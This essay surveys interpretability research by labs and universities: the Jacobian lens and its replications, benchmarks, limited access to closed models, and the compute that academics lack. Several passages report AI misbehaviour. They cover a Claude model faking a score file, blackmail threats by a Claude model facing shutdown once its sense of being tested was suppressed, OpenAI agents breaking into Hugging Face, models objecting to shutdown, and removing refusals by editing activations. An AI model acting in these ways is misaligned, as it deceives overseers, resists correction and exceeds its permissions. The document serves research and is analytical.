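The third method did begin inside a lab. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, immediately or later in the text. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), gives the example of the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude answers "8" without writing "spider", but the lens shows "spider" partway through the layers. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6".

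For each layer $\ell$, the researchers compute

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The derivative measures how a tiny change in the activation at token $t$ would alter the final layer's activation at the same token or a later one, $t'$. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and 1,000 prompts, which removes effects specific to one text. The resulting matrix, $J_\ell$, replaces all the remaining layers, and $W_U$ is the model's own matrix for turning a final activation into a score for every token. Without $J_\ell$, the formula is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020.

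The lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the set of activations that can be formed by combining a few of these directions. They argue that it resembles the "global workspace" from a neuroscience theory, a small shared channel whose contents the rest of the brain can use. In their experiments, Claude could report the contents of the J-space and reason with them, but it could still write fluently without the J-space.

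Anthropic published the summary on 6 July 2026, with code for the main methods, a Neuronpedia demonstration on open-weight models and reviews by invited experts. Nanda had received a draft in advance and carried out a replication on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, two MATS trainees. His review, which includes the replication, appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

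Nanda considers the core claims replicated, though the individual results varied:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|
| Changing what the model reports by swapping J-space contents | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Concepts shared across languages | Replicated |
| Facts that take two steps | Swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the middle step |
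| Planning rhymes | Failed |
| Arithmetic in several steps | Failed |
| Division of the layers into bands | Similar, but less clean |

Nanda acknowledges that the two failures may come from mistakes in the replication or from Qwen being a weaker model. The results on two-step facts are also inconclusive, because his questions may have been too easy. If the directions for "France" and "Paris" are closely related, swapping one may amount to swapping the other.

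A J-lens takes far less computing power than a set of dictionaries. It requires one backward pass (the calculation that training uses to trace effects back through a network) per activation entry for each prompt. Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 entries per activation, so ten prompts require 53,760 passes. According to Nanda, tests in the original study show that ten prompts give almost as good a lens as 1,000, and his main replication used 25. His group also fitted a lens to a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model in about an hour on eight H200 chips, using four prompts, though they didn't check it carefully.

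Researchers who fit their own lenses depend less on suppliers of dictionaries. Neither Gemma Scope release covers Gemma 4, so a researcher who wants a dictionary for it has to train one or wait. *RepBench* (2026), a study of how models represent their capabilities, includes Gemma 4 models and fits a separate J-lens to each of its twelve models.

### What outsiders found with the lens

Researchers soon used the J-lens for questions the original study had left open. The brain is thought to maintain its workspace through circulating signals, whereas a standard transformer passes information through its layers once. Gurnee and colleagues did not know whether a stack of layers could do the same job as circulation. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) tested two small open models that run the same layers repeatedly. Ouro passes through 48 layers four times, and Huginn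 repeats a block of four layers 16 times. Wang and Reid work at Fin AI Research, part of the software company Intercom, so they are neither academics nor frontier lab employees.

Wang and Reid used Anthropic's fitting code and took Qwen3.6-27B as their standard model. Both looped models, Ouro and Huginn, had something like a workspace, but the researchers had to edit it differently in each. Ouro rebuilds the workspace's contents in every loop, so an edit lasts only if the researcher repeats it in all the remaining loops. In Huginn, an edit acts only within about two repetitions. In 97 attempts, Huginn never named a concept that the researchers had inserted from outside, though they could almost always redirect concepts it had computed itself. Two of Wang and Reid's early findings disappeared when they replaced a list of the top eight words with a more careful measure, which suggests that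 reading such lists by eye can mislead.

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, studied what happens inside a model when it gives in to a majority. They are at Delft University of Technology and Sun Yat-sen University, and they used the ready-made lenses on Neuronpedia for three of their four models. The experiment works as follows:

1. The model completes a statement such as "The capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is". To do so it must work out the middle step, Spain, which appears nowhere in the text.
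2. Three scripted participants then all give the same wrong answer, such as Rome.
3. The model answers again, and the researchers read its activations just before the answer.
4. If it now gives the wrong answer, they check whether "Spain" is among the lens's top 100 tokens, and compare this with an unrelated country.

In Qwen3.5-4B, the original middle step appeared 85 percentage points more often than the unrelated one, even though the model had changed its answer. The difference was 22 points in Qwen3.6-27B, 24 in Gemma 4 E4B and 3 in Llama 3.1 8B. When Ni and Zou hid each model's first answer from it, the difference ranged from 25 to 43 points across the four models. Inserting the original middle step into the activations restored the original answer only in the two Qwen models. A group that had tested only Qwen would have reported a much more general result than the evidence supports.

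The J-lens also had less of an advantage over the logit lens in this test than the top-100 figures suggest. The logit lens rarely put the middle step in its top 100, but still tended to rank that step above the unrelated country. Without the cut-off, the logit lens did about as well as the J-lens on the larger Qwen model and slightly better on Gemma.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an effect that lay outside the J-space. Swapping only the J-space part of an activation left the acceptance rate at 45–47%, about where it started, while swapping the rest reduced it to zero. This fits Anthropic's account, in which most processing happens outside the J-space, but it means a safety monitor limited to the J-space could miss whatever determines an outcome.

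These studies extend a lab's method to new architectures and find differences between model families, which goes well beyond repeating the lab's experiment on a smaller model. They began with the lab's idea, and two relied on its code or on ready-made lenses.

### Benchmarks and causal theory

Universities have contributed most to the question of what counts as a correct explanation. Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts and colleagues at Stanford developed causal abstraction, a theory for testing whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. Suppose the algorithm for adding two-digit numbers stores whether the ones digits produce a carry. They do in 27 + 15 but not in 21 + 13. If a researcher runs 21 + 13 and patches in the carry from 27 + 15, the algorithm predicts 44 instead of 34. A network that follows the algorithm should also output 44. Researchers score the explanation by the share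 of such predictions that come true.

The *MIB* benchmark, by a team mostly from universities, uses this score to compare methods that look for a variable such as the carry. A second part of the benchmark compares methods that look for circuits. Let $m$ measure how strongly the model prefers the right answer, $N$ be the whole model, and $C_k$ be a circuit that keeps a fraction $k$ of its edges. The activations on all the other edges come from a different prompt, and $\varnothing$ is the case where no edge survives. Then

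$$f(C_k) = \frac{m(C_k) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

is 1 if the circuit does as well as the whole model. The benchmark combines the results for circuits of different sizes into two scores:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert\,dk$$

A high CPR means that the method finds the parts that help with the task, and a low CMD means that its circuits behave like the full model. A method can do well on CPR but poorly on CMD, because a circuit that leaves out components working against the right answer may outperform the full model, which raises both metrics.

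In the benchmark, the best method for finding variables was the Stanford group's, which learns a direction from examples of the variable. SAE latents did no better than the model's ordinary neurons. The SAEs were at a disadvantage because their makers had trained them without knowledge of the tasks, but most people who use a ready-made dictionary use one trained this way. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, so even this test of a method that labs had promoted depended partly on a lab's release.

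Academics' other speciality is studying training, because Pythia and OLMo come with the checkpoints and data that companies keep private. Labs could study their own training runs in the same way, but they rarely publish enough detail for others to learn from the results.

### Results that labs took from universities, and the reverse

Labs have adopted academic methods besides transcoders. In the 2010s, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio at the Université de Montréal helped establish linear probes as a way to study networks. Anthropic used such probes in 2024 to detect models with hidden harmful behaviour, and Google DeepMind found them better than SAEs for spotting harmful requests.

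University researchers have also used findings from frontier labs without repeating the experiments. In 2022 Anthropic described induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern by finding its earlier occurrence in the text. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credits this discovery with helping researchers design better alternatives to the transformer, such as H3 and BASED. Stanford researchers led the work on both.

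About a third of the papers in the CSET sample had authors from both universities and companies. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets out a research agenda and has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT, Harvard, Northeastern, EleutherAI and others. Through fellowships such as Hanna's, a student may also develop a method at a lab and then study it at a university.

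Labs most reliably contribute scale, tools and studies of models that people use. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic gave it the task of improving a system's performance score. The model edited the score file instead, and the J-lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. Only the developer can look inside a commercial model before its release, though a university can build its own model that cheats.

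### Who sets the agenda?

This division is arguably efficient. A company that trains dictionaries for every layer of a model saves hundreds of groups from repeating the work, and those groups can instead run tests that the company has little reason to run. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, writing that the field suits academic and independent researchers because it resembles basic science and much of it doesn't need huge computing resources. For example, Nanda's trainees had no access to Claude, yet they soon used the J-lens to find something that the original study had not reported. On ambiguous sentences, Qwen's lens showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean", and suppressing them seemed to make the model worse at recognising puns. Nanda calls this result preliminary.

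Critics reply that an efficient division can still leave one side choosing the questions. In *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)*, Moller argues that bias in corporate interpretability usually arises when a company decides what is worth knowing and how to present its findings, and seldom takes the form of false results. Moller cites Anthropic's work on models with hidden behaviour, which first showed that standard safety training can fail to remove such behaviour and then presented probes that detect it. Moller accepts that each step is good science, but argues that together they suggest the public should rely on the people who can see inside the model. Moller runs a publication about who gets to explain AI, and so also has an interest in the question.

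The J-lens gives this argument some support. Within about three months of Anthropic's announcement, researchers in several countries had used the lens in their own studies, and a university group would struggle to redirect so much work so quickly. But they didn't have to accept Anthropic's conclusions to use it, and several narrowed those conclusions. Labs have also lost control of their own agenda. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did much to make SAEs popular, but Google DeepMind later gave SAE research lower priority, partly because of negative results, some of them academic.

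The influence of funding and meetings is harder to judge. Apollo Research compiled the agenda by Sharkey and colleagues on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, so the labs were not its only sponsors or authors. Monitoring AI systems for dangerous reasoning is prominent in the agenda and is also a priority of the labs. Potts wrote his essay for a meeting on the next five years of interpretability that Anthropic and Goodfire organised, and in it he asked for different priorities: deeper theory, more improvements to models and less focus on AI safety.

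Potts's reason is that interpretability has not yet made AI much safer. When GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the instructions. As far as the public knows, he adds, nobody used a circuit or an activation to find the cause. OpenAI could have looked at activations without telling anyone.

### Claims that only the developer can test

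Anthropic's study of blackmail is a clearer example of the problem. In a test scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model never blackmails the executive. Anthropic reports that the J-lens shows "fake" and "fictional" while the model reads the emails, and that the model sometimes threatened blackmail when researchers suppressed these and related patterns. The researchers suggest that it had behaved well partly because it suspected a test.

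Nanda finds the lens readings fairly persuasive but is less sure about the suppression. Removing the pattern for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write "fake", and a model that hasn't written that a scenario is fake may behave differently for that reason alone. He still expects some real effect. One could separate the two explanations by banning the words from the model's output while leaving its activations alone, then comparing the results, but only Anthropic can make that comparison on Sonnet 4.5.

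Replication on an open model can't settle such a claim. If Qwen behaves like Claude, this supports the method but doesn't show what Claude suspected. If Qwen behaves differently, Anthropic can reasonably answer that Qwen is a weaker model, as Nanda suggested for the failures with rhymes and arithmetic. Outsiders can check whether the J-lens works, but they have to rely on Anthropic's account of what it found in Claude.

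Some critics think the presentation makes this worse. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, on his site The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel writes that the difference between press releases and research is getting "thinner and thinner", and complains that the workspace study is too long for anyone to answer promptly. axrlab's *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* reports a more testable objection from Hoel, that Anthropic's own code doesn't show a clear three-part division of the layers in open-weight models. Nanda's replication supports this objection, with four or five overlapping bands in Qwen.

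Anthropic addresses the problem largely through what it releases. Hoel could make his objection about the layers because the code was public. The company also let its reviewers influence the study. Dehaene and colleagues describe several rounds of discussion. In these, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists behind the workspace theory, asked whether concepts enter the J-space all at once, as the theory predicts for the brain. Anthropic then ran further tests and reported that ambiguous input stays ambiguous in the early layers but settles on one reading in the later ones. The two neuroscientists had also doubted an estimate that the J-space holds about 25 concepts at a time. Further analysis suggested that many of these were facets of the same few ideas, perhaps six in total.

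This is more than most outside scientists get. But Anthropic chose the reviewers, ran the experiments they proposed, and decided which results to publish. Nanda says he would like to try the lens on Gemini. That would test it on a second closed model, but again only Google's employees could check the details.

Anthropic has also released models that translate the activations of versions of Qwen, Gemma and Llama into ordinary sentences, according to comments in the Hacker News thread *Natural Language Autoencoders*. One commenter called this "huge news" for the open-weight community. Another replied that it "does not count", arguing that Anthropic will use the research on Claude and never release Claude's weights.

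## What can academics not study?

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account of what happened inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 because they don't have its weights. Other questions can stay out of reach even when a model's weights are public, because researchers may also need its training data or lack the hardware to run it.

| What is missing | A question academics cannot answer | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
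| Weights | When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, did their activations represent it as a real company or as part of a test? | The weights, or remote access to activations |
| Training data and checkpoints | Did a company's model learn to object to being shut down from examples, or did it generalise from something else? | That model's data and checkpoints |
| Details of the training process | Does a company's reinforcement learning make a model's written reasoning a worse guide to how it reached its answer? | The model before and after, the rewards, and the full reasoning |
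| Old versions | What changed inside GPT-3.5 between March and June 2023? | Both versions, with their weights |
| Computing power | Do the circuits in a 9-billion-parameter model also exist in an open model with a trillion parameters? | Enough memory to run the larger model |

### Models that only their developers can open

Academics can't patch activations in a deployed Claude, GPT or Gemini model. This limit matters most when a model does something alarming. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Outsiders who receive the logs can study what the agents wrote and did. To find out whether the agents' activations represented Hugging Face as a real company, a researcher would have to read the activations, change them, and see whether the agents still attacked. Anthropic did something similar with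 its blackmail scenario, but academics can't do it with OpenAI's agents unless OpenAI lets them.

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, collected 66 AI safety papers from 2020 to April 2023 to measure how model access differs across the field. In 26 of the 37 papers from private firms, the researchers studied only models that their own organisation had built. Only one of the 18 academic teams did so, and the others used APIs, open models or a mixture. None of the 25 interpretability papers relied on an API alone. Bucknall and Trager began their search with the publications of five AI organisations, so they probably overcounted lab research, but this doesn't explain why the two groups studied such different models.

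### Where a company model's behaviour came from

Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 AI researchers, most of them academics. One wanted to know which behaviours a model learns from human feedback without being specifically trained to show them. Ethan Perez and colleagues had reported that training on human feedback made models more likely to object to being shut down. This result would be worrying if the models had generalised from unrelated training, but much less so if the fine-tuning data contained examples of the behaviour. Without the data, the researcher said, "it's hard to know ... what to conclude".

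Researchers can trace a fully open model's behaviour to particular training examples, as Xiao and Aranguri did for OLMo 2's compliance with harmful requests. Nobody outside the companies that trained them can do this for Claude, Llama or Qwen, because their full training data isn't public, even though Llama's and Qwen's weights are.

### Training methods and hidden reasoning

Another researcher wanted to compare two ways of fine-tuning the same model: supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements determine the reward. OpenAI's API offered only supervised fine-tuning, and the researcher didn't know whether it adjusted the whole model or only a small part. In one project, the team assumed that it adjusted only a small part, and fine-tuned a second model that way to make the two roughly comparable.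 If the assumption was wrong, the comparison was unfair.

In an example from Bucknall and Trager, the pseudonymous writer janus tried in 2022 to explain an OpenAI model's behaviour as an effect of RLHF. After publication, several credible sources told janus that the model hadn't undergone RLHF, so the proposed explanations no longer applied. By contrast, Google researchers led by Jerry Wei decided not to compare OpenAI's InstructGPT with GPT-3 in one experiment because they couldn't tell whether instruction tuning was the only difference between them.

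A newer problem is that closed products may hide some of the intermediate steps that reasoning models write before they answer (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026, *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*). Anyone who runs an open-weight reasoning model can see all the steps. A researcher can then test whether they reflect the model's computation by comparing them with the activations, or by changing a step and checking whether the answer changes. If a company shows only a summary, an outsider can't tell whether the model skipped a step or the summary left it out.

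Academics can't find out what a company's own reinforcement learning does to a model. Companies adjust their products in response to users' feedback, and a university can't recreate that from public data. Academics can still study reinforcement learning in general, since Ai2 releases the data it used for Olmo 3.

### Versions that disappear

Researchers sometimes lose access to a closed model before anyone can explain a result from it. The computer scientists Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers. According to Michaelov and colleagues, performance differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Neither version of GPT-3.5 is still available, so outsiders can't repeat the test, and they never had access to the activations that might have shown what changed.

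A model can also change while keeping its name. When Michaelov and colleagues wrote their paper, GPT-4o had three dated versions, and OpenAI could change the default whenever it released another. The name "GPT-4o" alone therefore doesn't identify which version a paper tested. Some products also adapt to a user's past conversations, so two researchers who send the same prompt on the same day may not be testing the same system.

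Downloaded weights don't change, but the supplier can replace or delete the public copy. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to record where and when they downloaded a model, and to store a copy if they can. Researchers should also report their hardware and software, which can affect the results even when the weights are identical.

### Which conclusions a closed model can support

Many academics still study closed models by prompting them. Michaelov and colleagues examine which scientific conclusions prompting can support. The difficulties they find include model versions disappearing.

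They call another the credit assignment problem. Besides a language model, a chatbot may have hidden instructions from the developer, filters, web search or a calculator. If it multiplies two large numbers correctly, the language model may have done the calculation or passed it to a tool. Likewise, if one company's chatbot beats another's on a test, a better language model may not be the reason.

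The information restriction problem arises because a model's text output reveals little about what the model computed. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's predictions are physically plausible. The prompt describes a camper who forgot her pillow and filled an old sweater with something instead. A good model should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if its first choice is neither, but the text output shows only the first choice. Asking the model which of the two words makes more sense would also test how well it answers questions. Larger and more heavily fine-tuned models have an advantage in answering questions, so closed models may look better than they should.

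Michaelov and colleagues reach these conclusions:

| Aim of the research | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Produce solutions that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate a model | Only if the version stays fixed | Yes |
| Compare models | Only if researchers can also separate each model from the rest of the product | Yes |
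| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only if the developer also supplies the missing information | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from internals | No | Sometimes; data or training code may be necessary |

Developers could address all three problems by letting users choose an exact version and guaranteeing access to it for a reasonable period, offering the language model without the rest of the product, and supplying probabilities for any token the user asks about. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to use an open-weight model wherever possible and otherwise to justify their choice in the paper. They provide a checklist for this and argue that reviewers should be able to reject papers that ignore it. They make an exception for studies of how chatbots affect people, which should generally use the products that people use.

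This advice works well for questions about language models in general, which a researcher could study in any good model, but less well for questions about a particular product. Someone who studies Qwen to learn why Claude behaved in a certain way will get a reliable answer about Qwen, but it will apply to Claude only if Qwen turns out to be a good surrogate. The "no" for research on internals also depends on Michaelov and colleagues' definition of a closed model as a system that takes in text and returns text. Some of this research would become possible if a company let outsiders run experiments on activations without handing over the weights.

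### Projects that researchers dropped

Seven of the 12 researchers told Bucknall and Trager that access had been a major factor in which projects they pursued. All seven worked mainly in academia. One recalled "entire projects that we might have done" with better access, and said the lab had settled on others. Another couldn't study how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour because they had no practical way to fine-tune it. The largest open models of the time didn't help, because fine-tuning them was too expensive and complicated.

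A third example comes closest to mechanistic interpretability. The researcher wanted to know how models handle temporary names, as when a user writes "let X denote sunflowers" and then refers to X. GPT-4 did this easily, but outsiders couldn't examine its internals. They could examine the internals of an open 20-billion-parameter model from EleutherAI, but it often struggled with the task. The researcher doubted it was worth looking for a mechanism in a model that couldn't do the task reliably.

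Twelve interviews are too few to show how common such decisions are, and only two of the researchers interviewed worked on interpretability. Bucknall and Trager thought that limited access to large models was not yet hindering interpretability research, because its methods worked mainly on very small models. But Anthropic soon applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model whose internals outsiders couldn't inspect.

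Open models have also improved. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that open models had trailed closed ones by about four months early that year. A researcher who wanted to study temporary names today could probably find an open model that handles them, but an open model still would not help the researchers who wanted to know about OpenAI's training methods.

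### Why labs withhold access, and what graded access could offer

Bucknall and Trager discuss several reasons for keeping models closed. One is misuse, since a company can't take back weights that criminals have downloaded. Another is competition. OpenAI cited safety and competition when it withheld GPT-4's size, architecture and training data. Sharing training data can also create legal problems, and running experiments for outsiders costs money.

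If open models are only about four months behind closed ones, withholding weights mostly delays misuse rather than preventing it. A delay can still be valuable when the capability is dangerous, because it gives governments and potential victims time to prepare. Misuse is also a reason to restrict access to activations. If an API let anyone edit them freely, users could switch off a closed model's refusals, as Arditi and colleagues did with open models.

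Companies also worry about theft, and an API that reveals activations can reveal weights too. Suppose a part of the model multiplies an activation $x$, a list of $n$ numbers, by a weight matrix $W$ to produce $y = Wx$. A user collects $x$ and $y$ for $n$ tokens, choosing them so that no $x$ is a combination of the others. With these lists as the columns of two tables, $X$ and $Y$, the user can calculate the weights:

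$$Y = WX \quad\Rightarrow\quad W = YX^{-1}$$

In a model as wide as Gemma 3 27B, $n$ is 5,376, so a text of roughly 4,000 words might be enough to recover one matrix. Rounding makes the result approximate, and the user would have to repeat the calculation for every matrix whose inputs and outputs the API shows. Bucknall and Trager consider this a realistic way to steal a model if users have comprehensive access to activations.

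A company could avoid this by returning the results of experiments and keeping the activations to itself. For the Colosseum experiment, a researcher would submit the two prompts and name a layer and a token. The company's server would do the three runs and send back one number, the effect of the patch. One interviewee thought that causal tracing, a form of patching that maps where a model stores facts, could work roughly this way. Another objected that even such experiments would reveal much of the model's architecture, such as the number of attention and MLP layers.

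Such a service would suit established experiments better than new ones, because a researcher with an idea it didn't support would have to ask for a new function and wait. One interviewee said that for interpretability "you'd need everything". Training an SAE requires billions of activations, so the company would have to train it or run the researcher's training code on its own machines.

Bucknall and Trager propose "structured access", in which a research API gives each researcher the least access that the project requires. An independent board could decide what access each researcher gets, with more sensitive access for those who sign confidentiality agreements. The API would offer token probabilities, stable versions, fine-tuning, related models of different sizes and more information about training, which would have helped several of the researchers they interviewed. But the proposal does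 little for mechanistic interpretability because it leaves out reading and changing activations, on the grounds that these are sensitive and the methods that use them were still immature. Immaturity is a weaker reason now than it was in 2023, because Anthropic uses such methods to check its own models before release. Confidentiality could also prevent researchers from publishing the details that others need to check their work.

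Access to closed models in 2026 falls short even of this proposal. In March, Michaelov and colleagues knew of no closed model that let outsiders see its internal states. They also knew of none since the original GPT-3 and AI21 Labs' early model Jurassic-1 that gave probabilities for any token the user chose, and of no company that guaranteed long-term access to exact model versions. OpenAI's researcher access programme, as Bucknall and Trager described it in 2023, made API use cheaper for academics but didn't give them access to the models' internal states.

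Governments have done little to change this. According to a notice about Mozilla Foundation's *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, the EU's AI Act requires developers to assess risks but doesn't set minimum conditions for outside scrutiny. At the time of Mozilla's review, Britain and the United States had only non-binding proposals.

### Open models that few universities can run

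Most academics study models much smaller than the best open ones, which are only months behind the leading closed models. The study of letter counting described earlier used models from 2024 with at most 9 billion parameters, while the largest open models have more than a trillion. The weights of these larger models are available, but they are hard to fit into memory.

At one byte per parameter, a trillion parameters take up 1,000 gigabytes. A common type of research GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the number required is

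$$\frac{1{,}000\ \text{GB}}{80\ \text{GB}} = 12.5$$

or at least thirteen GPUs, before the researcher has stored any activations. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone need 25 GPUs.

Running the model takes about 20% more memory than loading it, according to Solaiman and colleagues. That raises the total to 1,200 gigabytes, or fifteen 80-gigabyte GPUs. At their early-2025 price of about $25,000 each, these would cost $375,000, not including servers. Newer chips have more memory, but a machine with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes, which is still slightly too little. Long inputs need additional memory, and the longest input Llama 3.1 405B allows needs another 123 gigabytes. Fully fine-tuning that model, which a researcher might do to see how its internals change, requires 3.25 terabytes, or 41 of the same GPUs.

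These numbers are far beyond what most academics have. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and the common range was one to eight. Many servers hold eight GPUs, so a model that needs thirteen has to be split between two machines with a fast connection, which 41% of respondents said their cluster didn't support. Few could rent GPUs instead, because 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The survey was small and spread by word of mouth, social media and academic Slack channels, so it may not represent the field. But *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still relied on it in November 2026.

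Newer studies of published papers give similar results. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) combined a survey of 229 first authors with data from papers published between 2022 and 2024. The median accepted paper used four GPUs. Published GPU counts tend to be too low, since 46% of the 140 papers they could check had used more GPUs than reported, often for experiments left out of the paper.

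Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language technology. Among the 2025 papers that gave a number, only 11.7% reported nine or more GPUs, and fewer still can have reached thirteen. These figures include papers from companies, which tend to report more powerful hardware. The median computing speed rose almost fourteenfold between 2020 and 2025, to about that of four A100s, mainly because researchers used newer chips and somewhat more of them. The extra speed shortens experiments but doesn't help researchers run a model that is too large for their GPUs' memory.

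Interpretability groups seem to be in much the same position. David Bau of Northeastern University, whose lab is well known for interpretability research, described its hardware at a US National Science Foundation workshop. According to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), each researcher had roughly one 48-gigabyte GPU for trying out ideas and shared a handful of machines with eight A100s each. Even with the 80-gigabyte version of the A100, one machine would have 640 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold a trillion parameters at one byte each.

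Computing resources also vary greatly between universities. One of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents worked at a liberal arts college whose only shared hardware was a desktop computer with four gaming GPUs. Another was in Switzerland, where universities were about to share 10,000 H100s. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the US universities with the most research activity used about three quarters of the computing time on national shared systems between 2014 and 2023.

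Some evidence suggests that computing power matters less than academics often claim. In an earlier CSET survey, more than 400 AI researchers considered talent a greater constraint than computing power, and academics and company researchers had similar concerns about computing. Hao and colleagues found no strong link between the number of GPUs and whether a paper came from academia or industry, although companies dominated the top end of total computing speed. Chen and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing capability was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentile points in citations.

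These results show that researchers can do influential work with modest hardware, but they are weaker evidence about the questions that researchers lack the computing power to study. People who chose their projects to suit four GPUs may not feel short of computing power, and studies of published papers miss the projects that nobody started.

Some interpretability methods, such as the J-lens, need much less computing power than others, and shared facilities that run large open models for outside researchers can help. But a group that wants to train dictionaries for every layer, or repeat an experiment on thousands of prompts, needs powerful hardware for a long time.

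Limited computing power also makes it harder for academics to replace missing data and checkpoints by training their own models. Khandelwal and colleagues measured how fast various GPUs could train Pythia models with the original settings, and estimated how long the complete training would take after they had optimised the software:

| Pythia model | Four A100s | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 3 days | 1 day |
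| 410 million | 12 days | 3 days |
| 1 billion | 18 days | 4 days |
| 2.8 billion | 71 days | 15 days |
| 6.9 billion | 170 days | 32 days |

According to these estimates, training takes less compute than many academics would expect. EleutherAI used 64 GPUs for three days to train the 1-billion-parameter model, or 192 GPU-days, and the optimised version takes 72. A group with four A100s could train the model in under three weeks. Training it with ten different seeds, as PolyPythias did for models of up to 410 million parameters, would take the same group six months.

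## Do findings on open models hold for closed ones?

A university group that wants to know how Claude works can study an open model in its place, called a surrogate model. The group finds that a certain mechanism produces a behaviour in open model A, sees the same behaviour in closed model B, and concludes that the same mechanism produces it there. Nobody outside the company can patch B's activations to check. The conclusion is true only if all of the following hold:

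1. The mechanism really produces the behaviour in A, and isn't a product of the chosen prompts or the research method.
2. It isn't peculiar to A's random seed.
3. B shows the behaviour on the same kind of input.
4. B produces it in the same way, despite differences in size, architecture, training text and fine-tuning.

Researchers can test the first two conditions on open models and the third through B's API. The fourth is harder to test, because two models can give the same answers but compute them differently. Sometimes, though, a mechanism has effects that outsiders can observe. For instance, if a model bases its answer on one sentence in the prompt, deleting that sentence should change the answer or at least the model's confidence in it.

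### Three levels of agreement

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) used such deletions to measure how well one model can stand in for another. The researchers work at Meta, and Philippe Chlenski had earlier co-written the study of transcoders in GPT-2 Small. They compared eleven models from four families: four Llama models, four sizes of Qwen 2.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They count the six they ran through APIs as closed, but three of those are large Llama models with public weights, so only the GPT and Gemini models are closed in the usual sense. Claude and GPT-5 are missing because their APIs return no log-probabilities.

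The main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions, each with a passage that contains the answer. For each question $x$, the team computed the log-odds,

$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{true} \mid x) - \log P(\text{false} \mid x)$$

which are positive if the model leans towards "true". They also reveal a little about the model's internals. A model scores each token by comparing its final activation $z$ with a direction for that token, so the log-odds equal $z \cdot v$, where $v$ is the direction for "true" minus the direction for "false". The other tokens in the vocabulary affect both probabilities equally and cancel out.

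**Prediction fidelity** is the squared correlation, $r^2$, between two models' log-odds over all the questions. It is 1 if a straight line converts one model's log-odds exactly into the other's, and 0 if no straight line predicts the other's log-odds better than their average does.

**Attribution fidelity** compares the effects of deletions. The team removed one sentence $i$ at a time from the prompt and recorded the change,

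$$\Delta\ell_i = \ell(x) - \ell(x \text{ without } i)$$

then computed $r^2$ between two models' changes over 27,516 sentences.

**Mechanistic fidelity** requires weights, so the team measured it only among the four Qwen models and Llama 3.1 8B. If $\Delta z$ is the change in the final activation after a deletion, then

$$\Delta\ell = \lVert \Delta z \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert \cos(\Delta z, v)$$

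Two models can therefore agree on how far a deletion moves the activation, on how closely the movement lines up with the answer direction, or on both. The team also compared how much attention the models pay to each sentence. These are the median values of $r^2$ on BoolQ:

| What the team compared | Two open models | One open model, one API model |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds (prediction) | 0.650 | 0.669 |
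| Deletion effects (attribution) | 0.399 | 0.404 |
| Average attention to each sentence | 0.904 | – |
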